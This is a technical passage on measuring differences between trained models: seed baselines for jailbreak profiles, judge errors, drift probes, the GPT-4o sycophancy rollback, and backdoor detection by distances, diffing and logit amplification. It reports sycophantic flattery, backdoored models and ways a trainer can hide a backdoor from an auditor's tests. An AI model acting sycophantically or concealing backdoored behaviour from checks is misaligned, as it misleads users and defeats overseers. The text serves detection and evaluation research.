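corrected r = r / √(ρₐ · ρ_b)

Here ρₐ and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles. A profile's reliability is the correlation one would expect between it and a second profile of the same model, measured in the same way. To estimate it, testers split the replies to each prompt into two halves, compute a profile from each half and correlate the two. Each half contains only half the replies, so this correlation, h, is too low. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts it to the full number of replies:

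ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

For example, h = 0.89 gives a reliability of 1.78/1.89, or 0.94.

Suppose two models have reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.95 and their profiles correlate at 0.930. The square root of 0.94 × 0.95 is 0.945, so the corrected correlation is 0.930/0.945 = 0.984, which means most of the apparent difference was noise. If the profiles had correlated at 0.767, the corrected value would be 0.812, and most of the difference would be real. When reliabilities are low, the correction is erratic and can give values above 1, because it divides by a small and uncertain number.

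### Jailbreak profiles of 150 models

These example numbers are close to real ones in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines whether a second model, pretrained on the same data and given the same safety training, fails on the same jailbreak prompts as the first.

They started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models pretrained on 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own sources, filtering and mixing. For each recipe, they took three models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They then gave each of these 75 base models the same further training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. They did this twice per model, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, producing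 150 models.

Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public collections 20 times, for a total of about 9.6 million replies. A judge called WildGuard labelled each reply as a refusal or non-refusal. Chang and colleagues then correlated the models' profiles of non-refusal rates, correcting for noise.

| What two models have in common | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, different order of safety training | 0.984 |
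| Same data, different pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Different data, different pretraining run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three rows was the same for all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues also tested one recipe at 150 and 300 million parameters, where the drop from a new pretraining run was slightly larger than at 1 billion. When they replaced that recipe's safety examples with others, the drop was 0.178.

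To check the noise correction, they repeated the safety training of twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how the computation was divided among GPUs. The correlation between a model and its repeat averaged 0.945 before correction and 0.9999 after.

These figures are seed baselines for jailbreak profiles. If a developer's new model has a jailbreak profile that correlates at 0.9 with the old model's, the change is much larger than reordering the safety training would cause in models from the same base, but smaller than the difference between most pairs of models pretrained separately from scratch.

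The data affects how often a model fails more than which prompts it fails on. The data recipe accounted for an estimated 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%. These shares are rough, with an interval of 12% to 70% for the recipe. One model per recipe is still a weak basis for comparing two datasets. When Chang and colleagues compared one model from each of two recipes, 23% of the time the ranking was the opposite of the one given by the averages of all six models per recipe.

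### Running the same seed again

A pretraining seed does not fully determine a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. In a separate test of such reruns, irregularities in GPU arithmetic, which also affect churn in image classifiers, made the weights differ after the first training step. By the end of pretraining, the parameter distance between each rerun and the original was about 94% of the distance between runs with different seeds.

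After safety training, the jailbreak profiles of models from these same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same data recipe, the average was 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run. Using the same seed therefore gave less than a fifth of the increase in similarity that came from sharing a run. On harmless prompts, models from same-seed runs were, if anything, less alike than models from runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851), so the small increase in similarity on jailbreaks may depend on the choice of prompts.

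Of two further runs, one shared only its initial weights with an existing run, and the other shared only its data order. Neither kind of sharing made the profiles measurably more alike. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, by contrast, found that sharing the initial weights reduced churn in small image classifiers. One possible explanation is that pretraining a language model takes far more steps, so tiny numerical differences have longer to grow, but neither experiment tested this.

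### What one model's failures reveal about another

Red teams, who look for a model's failures before others find them, often test a single model and report which attacks work best on it. Chang and colleagues tested how well such findings carry over to other models. Some of their prompts combine one of 91 attack templates, which are reusable wordings, with one of 300 harmful requests. The template with the highest success rate on one model also had the highest rate on the other in 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs pretrained separately on the same data.

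Choosing a single best template exaggerates the instability somewhat, because the top templates can be nearly tied and each success rate comes from only 5 to 24 prompts. But even when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25% of the time on a model from a separate run and 2% of the time on a model from the same run.

Jailbreak prompts that work very well on one model mostly work on others. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that succeeded most often on each model and tried them on a second model. When the second model came from a separate training run, the prompts succeeded about 93% as often as on the first. A fixed jailbreak set therefore still gives useful information about a retrained model, especially about its broad weaknesses, but it does not reliably predict the exact ranking of attacks or the result on a particular prompt.

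The profiles also identify a model's pretraining run and, less reliably, its data recipe. For each of the 75 pretraining runs, Chang and colleagues used one model as a reference, then matched the run's other model to the reference with the most similar profile. They found the right run all 75 times, and 98% of the time on average when they used a random 50 prompts instead of the full set. For models from a pretraining run that the references did not include, the match had the right data recipe in 24 of 50 cases, compared with two expected by chance.

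This sensitivity can be misleading, because a correlation over thousands of prompts averages over them. If a copy of one of these models no longer refused ten of the 3,212 prompts that the original always refused, but was otherwise unchanged, its correlation with the original would fall only from 1 to about 0.987. Reordering the safety training would lower the correlation by roughly as much. This estimate uses a standard deviation of about 0.34 for non-refusal rates across prompts, which the reliabilities that Chang and colleagues report imply.

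Looking at individual prompts would easily reveal this change, because a jump from 0 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 is far too large to be explained by chance. Smaller changes are harder to find. With thousands of prompts and 20 replies to each, a few rates near the middle of the scale will differ by around 0.5 between identical models by chance.

### Errors made by the judge

All 150 models had at most 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Chang and colleagues chose this size because the comparison needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data, and larger runs cost far more. The models also come from one family with similar training, so the size of the gap between runs is still unknown for frontier models.

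The other main limit is the accuracy of the judge, WildGuard. By its labels, the models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time on average. Two of the researchers then labelled 400 replies without seeing WildGuard's labels. WildGuard had correctly labelled nearly all the non-refusals, but almost half the replies it labelled as non-refusals were refusals. Adjusting for these false positives lowered the average rate to 27.8%, with an interval from 23.0% to 32.4%.

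False alarms could also have distorted the correlations. Two models from the same pretraining run write similar replies, so the judge may make the same mistake on both and make them look more alike than they are. To test this, the researchers labelled by hand 1,200 replies from four models to the same 100 prompts. With their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for pairs from the same run than for pairs from separate runs, compared with 0.203 higher with the judge's labels. These correlations are not corrected for noise. The interval for the 0.156 difference, 0.036 to 0.294, excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect quite uncertain.

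Other judges have been less accurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance, depending on the attack, the model under attack and the subject of the request. These were hard cases, because the human labels covered only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. In the 400-reply audit, WildGuard was about 80% accurate on replies to jailbreak prompts in general. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that attacks that make many attempts can appear more successful because each attempt is another chance for a false alarm.

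### Repeating a probe set after each update

A judge's errors matter less when a tester compares a model before and after a small change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that the errors cancel if the judge makes them equally often both times. That assumption seems reasonable for a lightly fine-tuned copy that writes in the same style. It is less safe for models from different developers, because judge accuracy varied strongly with the model in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

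Kaplan built a battery of probe sets, each covering one kind of behaviour, for two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether the model turns down resources and influence its task does not need. Another tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and a third contained 35 harmful requests. Kaplan compared each model with itself to measure how much difference arises by chance, then calculated the smallest change the battery would detect 80% of the time. For one model in its normal setting, this change was about 3 percentage points for the resource questions and 11 to 15 points for the harmful requests. A test with few prompts can therefore miss a substantial loss of refusals.

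Kaplan created changes of known strength by fine-tuning both models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, although one component fell by about 18 points.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers, and users can turn this off. The next table shows how much less often it gave the acceptable answer to the questions on resources than a copy fine-tuned only on correct medical advice did.

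| Share of harmful answers in training | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice. Both columns used the same weights and questions, and only the reasoning setting differed. A probe-set comparison of two models therefore holds for the settings tested, and changing a setting can reveal a hidden difference.

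Settings can change without the tester's knowledge when a company runs the model on its own servers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model's behaviour drifted under a fixed version name, although Anthropic, its developer, says it does not change the weights under a given name. One component of the model's answering bias halved while another stayed the same, which a single summary score could have hidden. The share of answers that the model reasoned before giving also rose from 59% to 100%. Rerunning an unchanged model alongside a new one helps separate such effects from a difference in weights.

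In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) compared 32 models from six families across releases by giving each the same 10,000 prompts. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the distance between two models' replies over all prompts. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest other model belonged to the same family, and newer models tended to be closer to those of other families. Because the prompts came from ordinary public benchmarks and the distance is an average, a change only in how a model responds to jailbreaks would barely affect the results.

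### Behaviour that nobody thought to probe

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

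OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update using test sets for mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, safety tests that focused mainly on malicious users, and a trial with a small number of real users. The test sets generally gave good results, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called that decision wrong.

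The sycophantic replies came up in everyday conversations, and OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of release. More unusual prompts would not necessarily have revealed it, because the tests lacked a score for sycophancy. A probe set can thus fail because it lacks the relevant prompts or because the judge scores the replies for something else. Comparing the old and new replies directly might have shown that the tone had changed, but someone would still have had to decide whether the change was bad.

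OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. But any such test relies on particular wordings, which can greatly affect the results. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models to confirm one of two equally defensible choices, such as a name for a cat, phrasing each question both neutrally and as a statement ending in "right?". Older models tended to agree more often with the "right?" version than with the neutral one, and newer models less often. Over successive releases, the effect went from +4 to −28 percentage points among GPT models and from +7 to −32 among Claude models.

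When Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by 19.6 points on average. Parikh points out that "maybe?" also weakens the statement, so part of the increase may be reasonable. Either way, a battery with only one of the two endings would have given a misleading picture of the trend. With "right?" alone, newer models would seem to have overcome sycophancy, or even overcorrected.

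Probe sets like Parikh's cost a few dollars or less per model, so researchers can rerun them on every release. Keeping the prompts fixed makes results comparable over time, but public prompts can end up in the training data of later models. A model may then improve on those prompts but not on similar ones. Parikh recommends using new prompts alongside the fixed ones.

Even a large prompt set gives little assurance about the kinds of input it leaves out. Attackers can keep changing their prompts until one succeeds, and a backdoored model has the same profile as a clean copy on every prompt that lacks the trigger. To find such differences, testers need methods that can discover inputs they did not think of, such as automatic searches for prompts on which two models behave differently.

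## Searching for inputs on which two networks differ

A tester who can run both models can use them to find test inputs instead of choosing the inputs beforehand. The tester then looks for an input that makes the difference between the two outputs as large as possible:

x* = argmax d(f(x), g(x)), with x in some allowed set

Testers search within an allowed set of inputs, such as all images close to a real photo. They can change an input in small steps that increase the difference between the two networks' outputs. They can also invert a model, which means constructing inputs that it classifies confidently, or run two language models on many prompts and have another language model propose how the replies differ. Running both models on an input that the search finds confirms that they differ on it. A differing input may still exist if the search finds nothing, and only a mathematical proof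 about the networks can rule that out.

### Following the gradient to a disagreement

*DeepXplore* (2017) describes an early search tool for image classifiers and malware detectors. It uses the gradient of a network's output with respect to its input, which gives the effect of a slight change to each pixel. Training relies on the same kind of calculation, but adjusts the weights and leaves the input alone. If two networks f and g both give an image the label c, the tool changes the image to increase

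f_c(x) − λ·g_c(x)

Here f_c and g_c are the probabilities that the networks assign to c, and λ sets the weight on lowering g_c. The tool changes the pixels slightly along the gradient, checks the networks' labels, and repeats until the labels differ. It also tries to activate neurons that earlier inputs left inactive, which makes the results more varied.

The researchers compared three well-known ImageNet classifiers, starting from 2,000 photos and allowing the tool only to brighten or darken a whole photo. It found between 1,969 and 1,996 inputs on which the classifiers disagreed, depending on the network. The boundaries between labels fall in slightly different places in separately trained networks, and a gradient search is good at finding inputs that lie between them. A disagreement is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with a model.

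The search took longer when the networks were more alike. In one test, the researchers compared a small digit classifier with versions trained on different numbers of examples, out of 60,000. The search needed 257 steps on average when the training sets differed by 10,000 examples, 504 for 1,000 and 616 for 100. When the training sets differed by a single example, the search found no input on which the networks differed in 1,000 steps, the same result as for two identical networks.

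A gradient search can also miss a large difference if nothing near the starting point leads towards it. In the earlier example of a moved threshold, both versions of the network output 0 for every x below 9.9. If the search starts at x = 5, the gradient of the difference is zero, so x never moves. A backdoor with a very specific trigger could be just as hard to find if the search starts from an ordinary photo.

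### Comparing how two models react to adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs can also show whether one model derives from another. This matters for safety because a model built on a flawed one may inherit its weaknesses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *ModelDiff*, start with ordinary images x₁ to xₙ and make an adversarial version xᵢ′ of each, using one of the two models. For each model they then compute a decision distance vector, the list of distances between its outputs on the two versions of each image:

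DDV_f = ( dist(f(x₁), f(x₁′)), …, dist(f(xₙ), f(xₙ′)) )

The similarity of two models is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which does not depend on the vectors' lengths. Suppose three image pairs give the vectors (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) for f, (0.8, 0.2, 0.7) for g and (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) for h. The similarity is 0.99 between f and g and 0.30 between f and h, so g is more likely than h to share an origin with f. Each entry in a vector is a distance between two outputs of the same model, so the method works even if one model classifies dog breeds and the other classifies flowers.

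Ordinary images alone are less informative because any competent classifier gives similar outputs for two cats and different outputs for a cat and a dog, so even unrelated models produce similar vectors. Small adversarial changes expose flaws in a model's decision boundaries, and models derived from it tend to inherit those flaws. In tests on models made directly from one another, using only ordinary images lowered the share of correct results to 61% of its usual level, and using only adversarial images lowered it to 86% of that level.

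Li and colleagues tested 144 pairs in which one model was derived from the other through fine-tuning, compression or imitation. They counted a result as correct if the pair scored higher than all 71 comparison pairs, in which an unrelated model replaced one of the two. The method was correct for 132 pairs, or 91.7%. All twelve failures involved "stolen" models, trained from scratch to reproduce another model's answers. The vectors therefore seem to reflect shared ancestry more than shared behaviour.

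When Li and colleagues had no access to either model's weights, they made adversarial images by trial and error. The share of correct results rose to between 70% and 80% after 20,000 to 60,000 changes, then fell with further changes because the images had begun to fool unrelated models too.

### Finding a backdoored model by its distance from clean ones

In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) tested which inputs best separate backdoored models from clean ones. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and pays a company to train an image classifier. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe, but suspects the company might add a backdoor. It can't detect one by repeating the training and comparing the weights, because two runs without a backdoor also give different weights.

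They studied semantic backdoors, which respond to a whole category of natural images rather than to a small mark. For example, a model might classify fruit and vegetables as horses. To make such models for CIFAR-10, they added training images from a random group of CIFAR-100 classes and labelled them all as one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. For Imagenette, a set of photos in ten ImageNet classes, they added images from another ImageNet class. The backdoored models were as accurate on normal images as clean models.

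For each setting, they trained 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks. The clean ones differed only in their seeds. A model's score is its median distance from the clean models:

s(θ) = median of d(θ, θᵢ) over the clean models θᵢ, leaving out θ itself

If the score is above a threshold, the authority declares the model backdoored. The clean models provide a seed baseline, and the threshold marks how far beyond it a model can be before the authority rejects it. Berta and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J, defined as

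J = (share of backdoored models caught) + (share of clean models passed) − 1

Guessing gives a J of about 0 and perfect separation gives 1. Catching 13 of 14 backdoored models and passing 13 of 14 clean ones gives 0.86. To keep the test fair, each of the 28 models was judged using a threshold set on the other 27.

The distance d compares two models on a set of inputs, so it requires the choices of P, d and A from the general formula for functional distance. Berta and colleagues tried all 100 combinations of these options:

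| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Training images, test images, adversarial images, inverted images, random noise |
| Distance on one input | Cross-entropy, KL, cosine distance of probabilities, cosine distance of logits, whether the labels differ |
| Aggregation | Mean, median, standard deviation, maximum |

To make the adversarial images, they changed each test image in ten gradient steps that made the model's answer worse. The inverted images were meant to resemble the backdoor images, but were made without access to any. For each class, they searched for activations in the layer just before the output that made the model confident of that class but pointed in a different direction from the activations for a real image of it. They then trained a small image-generating network to produce a picture with those activations, making ten pictures per class. For a model that classified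 fruit and vegetables as horses, the pictures for "horse" looked somewhat like fruit.

### Results on ordinary, adversarial and random images

The next table gives J with the standard deviation of the cosine distance between logits, the combination that worked most reliably. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The "robust" columns are for networks trained on adversarial images, in which each pixel could change by up to 4 or 8 brightness levels out of 255.

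| Inputs | CIFAR-10, standard | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Imagenette, standard | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Inverted | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

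With 28 models, each mistake lowers J by about 0.07, so scores of 0.86 and 0.79 differ by only one mistake. Even a perfect score has a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.80. Berta and colleagues also chose the distance and aggregation after seeing results on four of these six groups of models, which may have inflated the scores slightly. But test images scored higher than random noise in every column, usually by a wide margin.

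Decision distance vectors, an alternative distance, did about as well on CIFAR-10 but worse on Imagenette, with J between 0.29 and 0.79. K-Arm, a detector that looks for small trigger patterns, scored between −0.07 and 0.36. It probably failed because semantic backdoors have no such pattern.

The definitions suggest why logits and the standard deviation worked best, though Berta and colleagues give no formal explanation. Converting logits into probabilities hides most differences among the unlikely labels. For example, the logits (10, 2, 1) and (10, 1, 2) both give the first label a probability of about 0.9995. The cosine distance between the two sets of logits is about 0.01, but between the probabilities it is less than 0.0000001. The cosine also stays the same if a network doubles all its logits, so it doesn't measure differences in overall confidence.

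The standard deviation is useful when a backdoor affects some images much more than others. Suppose the distance between two clean models averages 0.10 over the test images, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a backdoor adds 0.3 to the distance on a random tenth of the images, the mean rises only to 0.13, while the standard deviation doubles to 0.10. The maximum would rise too, but it depends on a single image and can vary a lot from seed to seed. None of these statistics helps when the models differ on only one test image in 100,000, where adding 0.3 would raise the standard deviation from 0.05 to only 0.050009.

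### Why ordinary test images revealed the backdoor

The test images separated the models well even though they included no backdoor inputs, probably because the backdoors also changed how the models responded to other images. When Berta and colleagues tested the backdoored models on unfamiliar images from outside the backdoor category, the models often assigned these to the poisoned class too, almost as if it were a class for anything unusual. A change this broad can also shift the logits on normal images, even if the labels stay the same.

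The backdoors were also large. A CIFAR-100 group has 2,500 training images, half the number of real images in a CIFAR-10 class. Backdooring all ten classes at once made detection even easier, with a J of 1.00 for every kind of input except random noise. A backdoor that responds to a single phrase or a tiny mark might be much harder to detect.

The paper's abstract nevertheless recommends inverted images, based on later experiments in which the company knows how the authority will test the model. The company starts from a clean model and adds the backdoor, while training the new model to keep its logits on normal images close to the clean model's. This reduces the trace that detection with test images relies on. Inverted images were the most reliable choice against this attack, especially when the company tried hardest to hide the backdoor. The company can match the clean model on images it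 has, but inverted images are new ones that the authority generates to resemble the backdoor category. Inverted images also did best on a mixed group of models with hidden and unhidden backdoors.

However, inverted images gave a J of only 0.07 on a face-recognition task with ordinary backdoors and non-robust models, compared with 0.71 for training images. They also did poorly with one of the three other network designs that Berta and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. The authority can avoid such cases because it chooses the task and the network design.

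Training the comparison models takes roughly 100 times as much compute as training one model, though the authority can reuse them for as long as the task stays secret. The authority also needs the company's clean training data, so it cannot test a model trained on data the company keeps private. A large distance does not prove that the model has a backdoor, because a model could also fail the test if the company trained it for too short a time to save money.

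### Having a language model propose the differences

Gradient steps are harder to apply to prompts than to images, because a word can't change by a small amount as a pixel can. Many researchers instead compare language models' replies to a large set of prompts and look for patterns. This method, called output-based model diffing, requires only the ability to send prompts and read the replies. Other kinds of model diffing, such as those using crosscoders, compare the models' internal activations.

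In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of models on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash listed differences between the two replies. A program grouped differences with similar meanings, and Gemini summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers". The researchers kept a hypothesis only if at least 65% of the differences in its group pointed to the same model, and attributed it to that model.

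They then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A judge, again Gemini, read both replies without knowing which model the hypothesis was about. It decided which reply showed the behaviour more, or neither. From these decisions they computed

frequency = (prompts where the judge picked a reply) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts where it picked the predicted model) / (prompts where it picked a reply)

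Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into one score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). This score is 0.1 both for a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always in the predicted model, and for one that appears on every prompt but in the predicted model only 55% of the time. Keeping the numbers separate makes it possible to look for differences that are rare but consistent.

One test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, training that also makes it give harmful advice on other subjects. The method produced the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This hypothesis had 100% accuracy at a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. The method also found that the fine-tuned model's replies were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

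Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable properties of the text. A separate "reader" model processes both models' replies, and the method selects features that are active much more often for one model's replies than for the other's. The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the autoencoder's hypotheses were more literal. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the first method's hypothesis was that the newer version used more tables, while the autoencoder's was that it used more of the vertical bars and hyphens that form tables. A direct count confirmed that tables had become more common, rising from 0.7% to 13.9% of replies.

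In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) check more strictly than either of these methods whether a pattern could be due to chance. They group prompts by topic and have a language model propose one difference per group from about 20 pairs of replies. A second model then scores new replies without being told which model wrote them, and a statistical test limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. To test the method, they instructed a copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas, then looked for the change using prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one group of prompts revealed the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did.

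A persona can affect almost any reply, so it is easy to find even with unrelated prompts. Pope and colleagues report that their method finds no differences when the prompts do not bring out the change. This helps avoid false alarms, but it means an empty report could come from two identical models or from the wrong prompts.

### Can ordinary prompts reveal a rare difference?

In a sample of 1,000 prompts, a behaviour that appears on 3.4% of prompts will show up about 34 times, which is enough to form a group. One that appears on one prompt in 100,000 will probably not show up at all, and even if it did, a single case would not form a group.

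Kempf and colleagues had a failure of this kind with a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The model did so when asked what to wear to a wedding, but neither method detected the change on 1,000 WildChat prompts. Only 57 of those prompts seemed likely to bring it out, and even on those, the original and fine-tuned models each made the assumption in fewer than 7% of replies and did not differ significantly. The researchers then selected the 513 most suitable prompts from 19,855 in WildChat, but still found no significant difference. Prompts written for the purpose might have revealed one.

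Probabilities can contain more information than replies, because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including those it almost never chooses. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses these probabilities to find kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. It represents each of about 80 million words of existing text by the word's meaning in context and the probabilities that the two models gave it. A sparse autoencoder sorts the words into features, and a language model describes the features on which the two models clearly differ.

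*BehaviorBox* found the most differences between Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models of the same size, although they predicted text almost equally well on average. The 7-billion-parameter versions had perplexities of 9.86 and 9.80 (lower perplexity means better prediction). Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, and OLMo at semicolons and commas in certain contexts. Tjuatja and Neubig then had the 13-billion-parameter versions write freely and checked the new text for eight such differences. Six of them appeared. *BehaviorBox* is less suited to very rare cases, because it discards any feature that is active on fewer than ten words.

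Some methods look for small traces of a behaviour on prompts that do not trigger it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's at each position in ordinary web text. It records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then finds the tokens that appear most often in these lists across, for example, the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. The paper tests this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had 52 hidden biases and had been trained to conceal them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the biases. For instance, "chocolate" pointed to a false belief that the systems scoring AI answers prefer recipes with chocolate. The results also depended on the choice of text. A bias about colour words in Spanish answers showed up with Spanish or multilingual text, and one about writing probabilities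 as odds showed up with maths problems.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to exaggerate such traces until they appear in the replies. Goodfire, an interpretability company, generates each token from

amplified logits = new + α·(new − old)

where "old" and "new" are the logits before and after fine-tuning and α sets the strength. One test used a model with a backdoor that makes it repeat a hateful phrase when the prompt contains a trigger. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 of 5,000 replies, and with α = 1 in 1 of 50. In another test, a small model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad, gave harmful replies to a question about a marriage 1 time in 10,000, and 1 time in 30 with amplification. The amplified rates do not show how often the behaviour really occurs, but they give testers something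 to investigate.

Amplification found this backdoor because the backdoor's phrase leaked slightly into ordinary replies. Goodfire notes that a perfect backdoor would never produce its phrase without the trigger, and that neither of the two backdoored models it tried was perfect. An attacker who expects this test could probably reduce the leak by training the model to match a clean one on ordinary prompts, much as the company in Berta and colleagues' scenario did with images.

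## How CKA and related measures compare internal representations

Representational similarity measures compare two networks through the activations of a hidden layer instead of their outputs. A tester runs n inputs through one network and writes the activations of one layer as a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Running the second network on the same inputs gives a matrix Y. The measures then compare which inputs have similar activations in X with which have similar activations in Y. Subtracting Y from X would usually be meaningless, because neuron 5 in one network has no special connection with neuron 5 in the other, and the two layers may have different widths.

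### From activations to a CKA score

The most popular measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed for comparing neural networks. For example, suppose each layer has a single neuron and the inputs are pictures of a cat, a dog and a car. The neuron in network f has activations of 3, 3 and 0, so it responds to both animals. The neuron in network g has activations of 3, 0 and 0, so it responds only to the cat.

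The tester first centres each column by subtracting the neuron's mean over the inputs. This gives (1, 1, −2) for f and (2, −1, −1) for g. The tester then computes the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network as the dot product of their rows. In matrix form, these similarities are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ.

| Pair of inputs | Similarity in f | Similarity in g | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
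| Cat, cat | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Dog, dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car, car | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Cat, dog | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Cat, car | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Dog, car | −2 | 1 | −2 |

To compare the two matrices, the tester multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Pairs of different inputs appear twice in each matrix, so the total is 4 + 1 + 4 + 2 × (−2 + 4 − 2) = 9. Finally, the tester divides by the Frobenius norm of each matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Both norms are 6 here, so CKA is 9/36 = 0.25. In general,

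CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. The second form gives the same number and takes less memory when there are more inputs than neurons. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and researchers use 1 − CKA as a distance.

Linear CKA uses the dot product to measure how similar two inputs' representations are. Other versions use a different measure of similarity, or kernel. The RBF kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), is near 1 when xᵢ and xⱼ are close together and near 0 when they are far apart, and σ sets what counts as close. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from both kernels in most of their experiments, and most later work uses the linear one.

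### Which differences each measure ignores

Multiplying a representation X by a matrix Q with QQᵀ = I leaves the dot product between any two inputs' activations unchanged, because XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Rotations, reflections and reorderings of the neurons are all multiplications of this kind, so they do not change CKA. Centring removes any constant added to a neuron's activations, and the final division removes any factor that multiplies the whole layer.

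Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores much more. It finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs:

ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v

It then looks for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and gets correlations ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on. A common summary is the mean of their squares,

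CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ²) / p

where p is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. Stretching, mixing or rotating the neurons with any invertible matrix does not change which weighted sums are possible, so it does not change the score. The argument for ignoring all these changes, as Klabunde and colleagues explain, is that the next layer's weights could undo them.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation of full rank (one with no redundant rows). With 1,000 neurons and 500 inputs, for example, some weighted sum of neurons can usually reproduce any pattern of 500 values, so every correlation is 1. They also point out that the size of a direction carries information, since networks trained from different seeds tend to share their largest directions.

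Procrustes distance allows only rotations and reflections. It turns X to fit Y as closely as possible and measures what is left:

d² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

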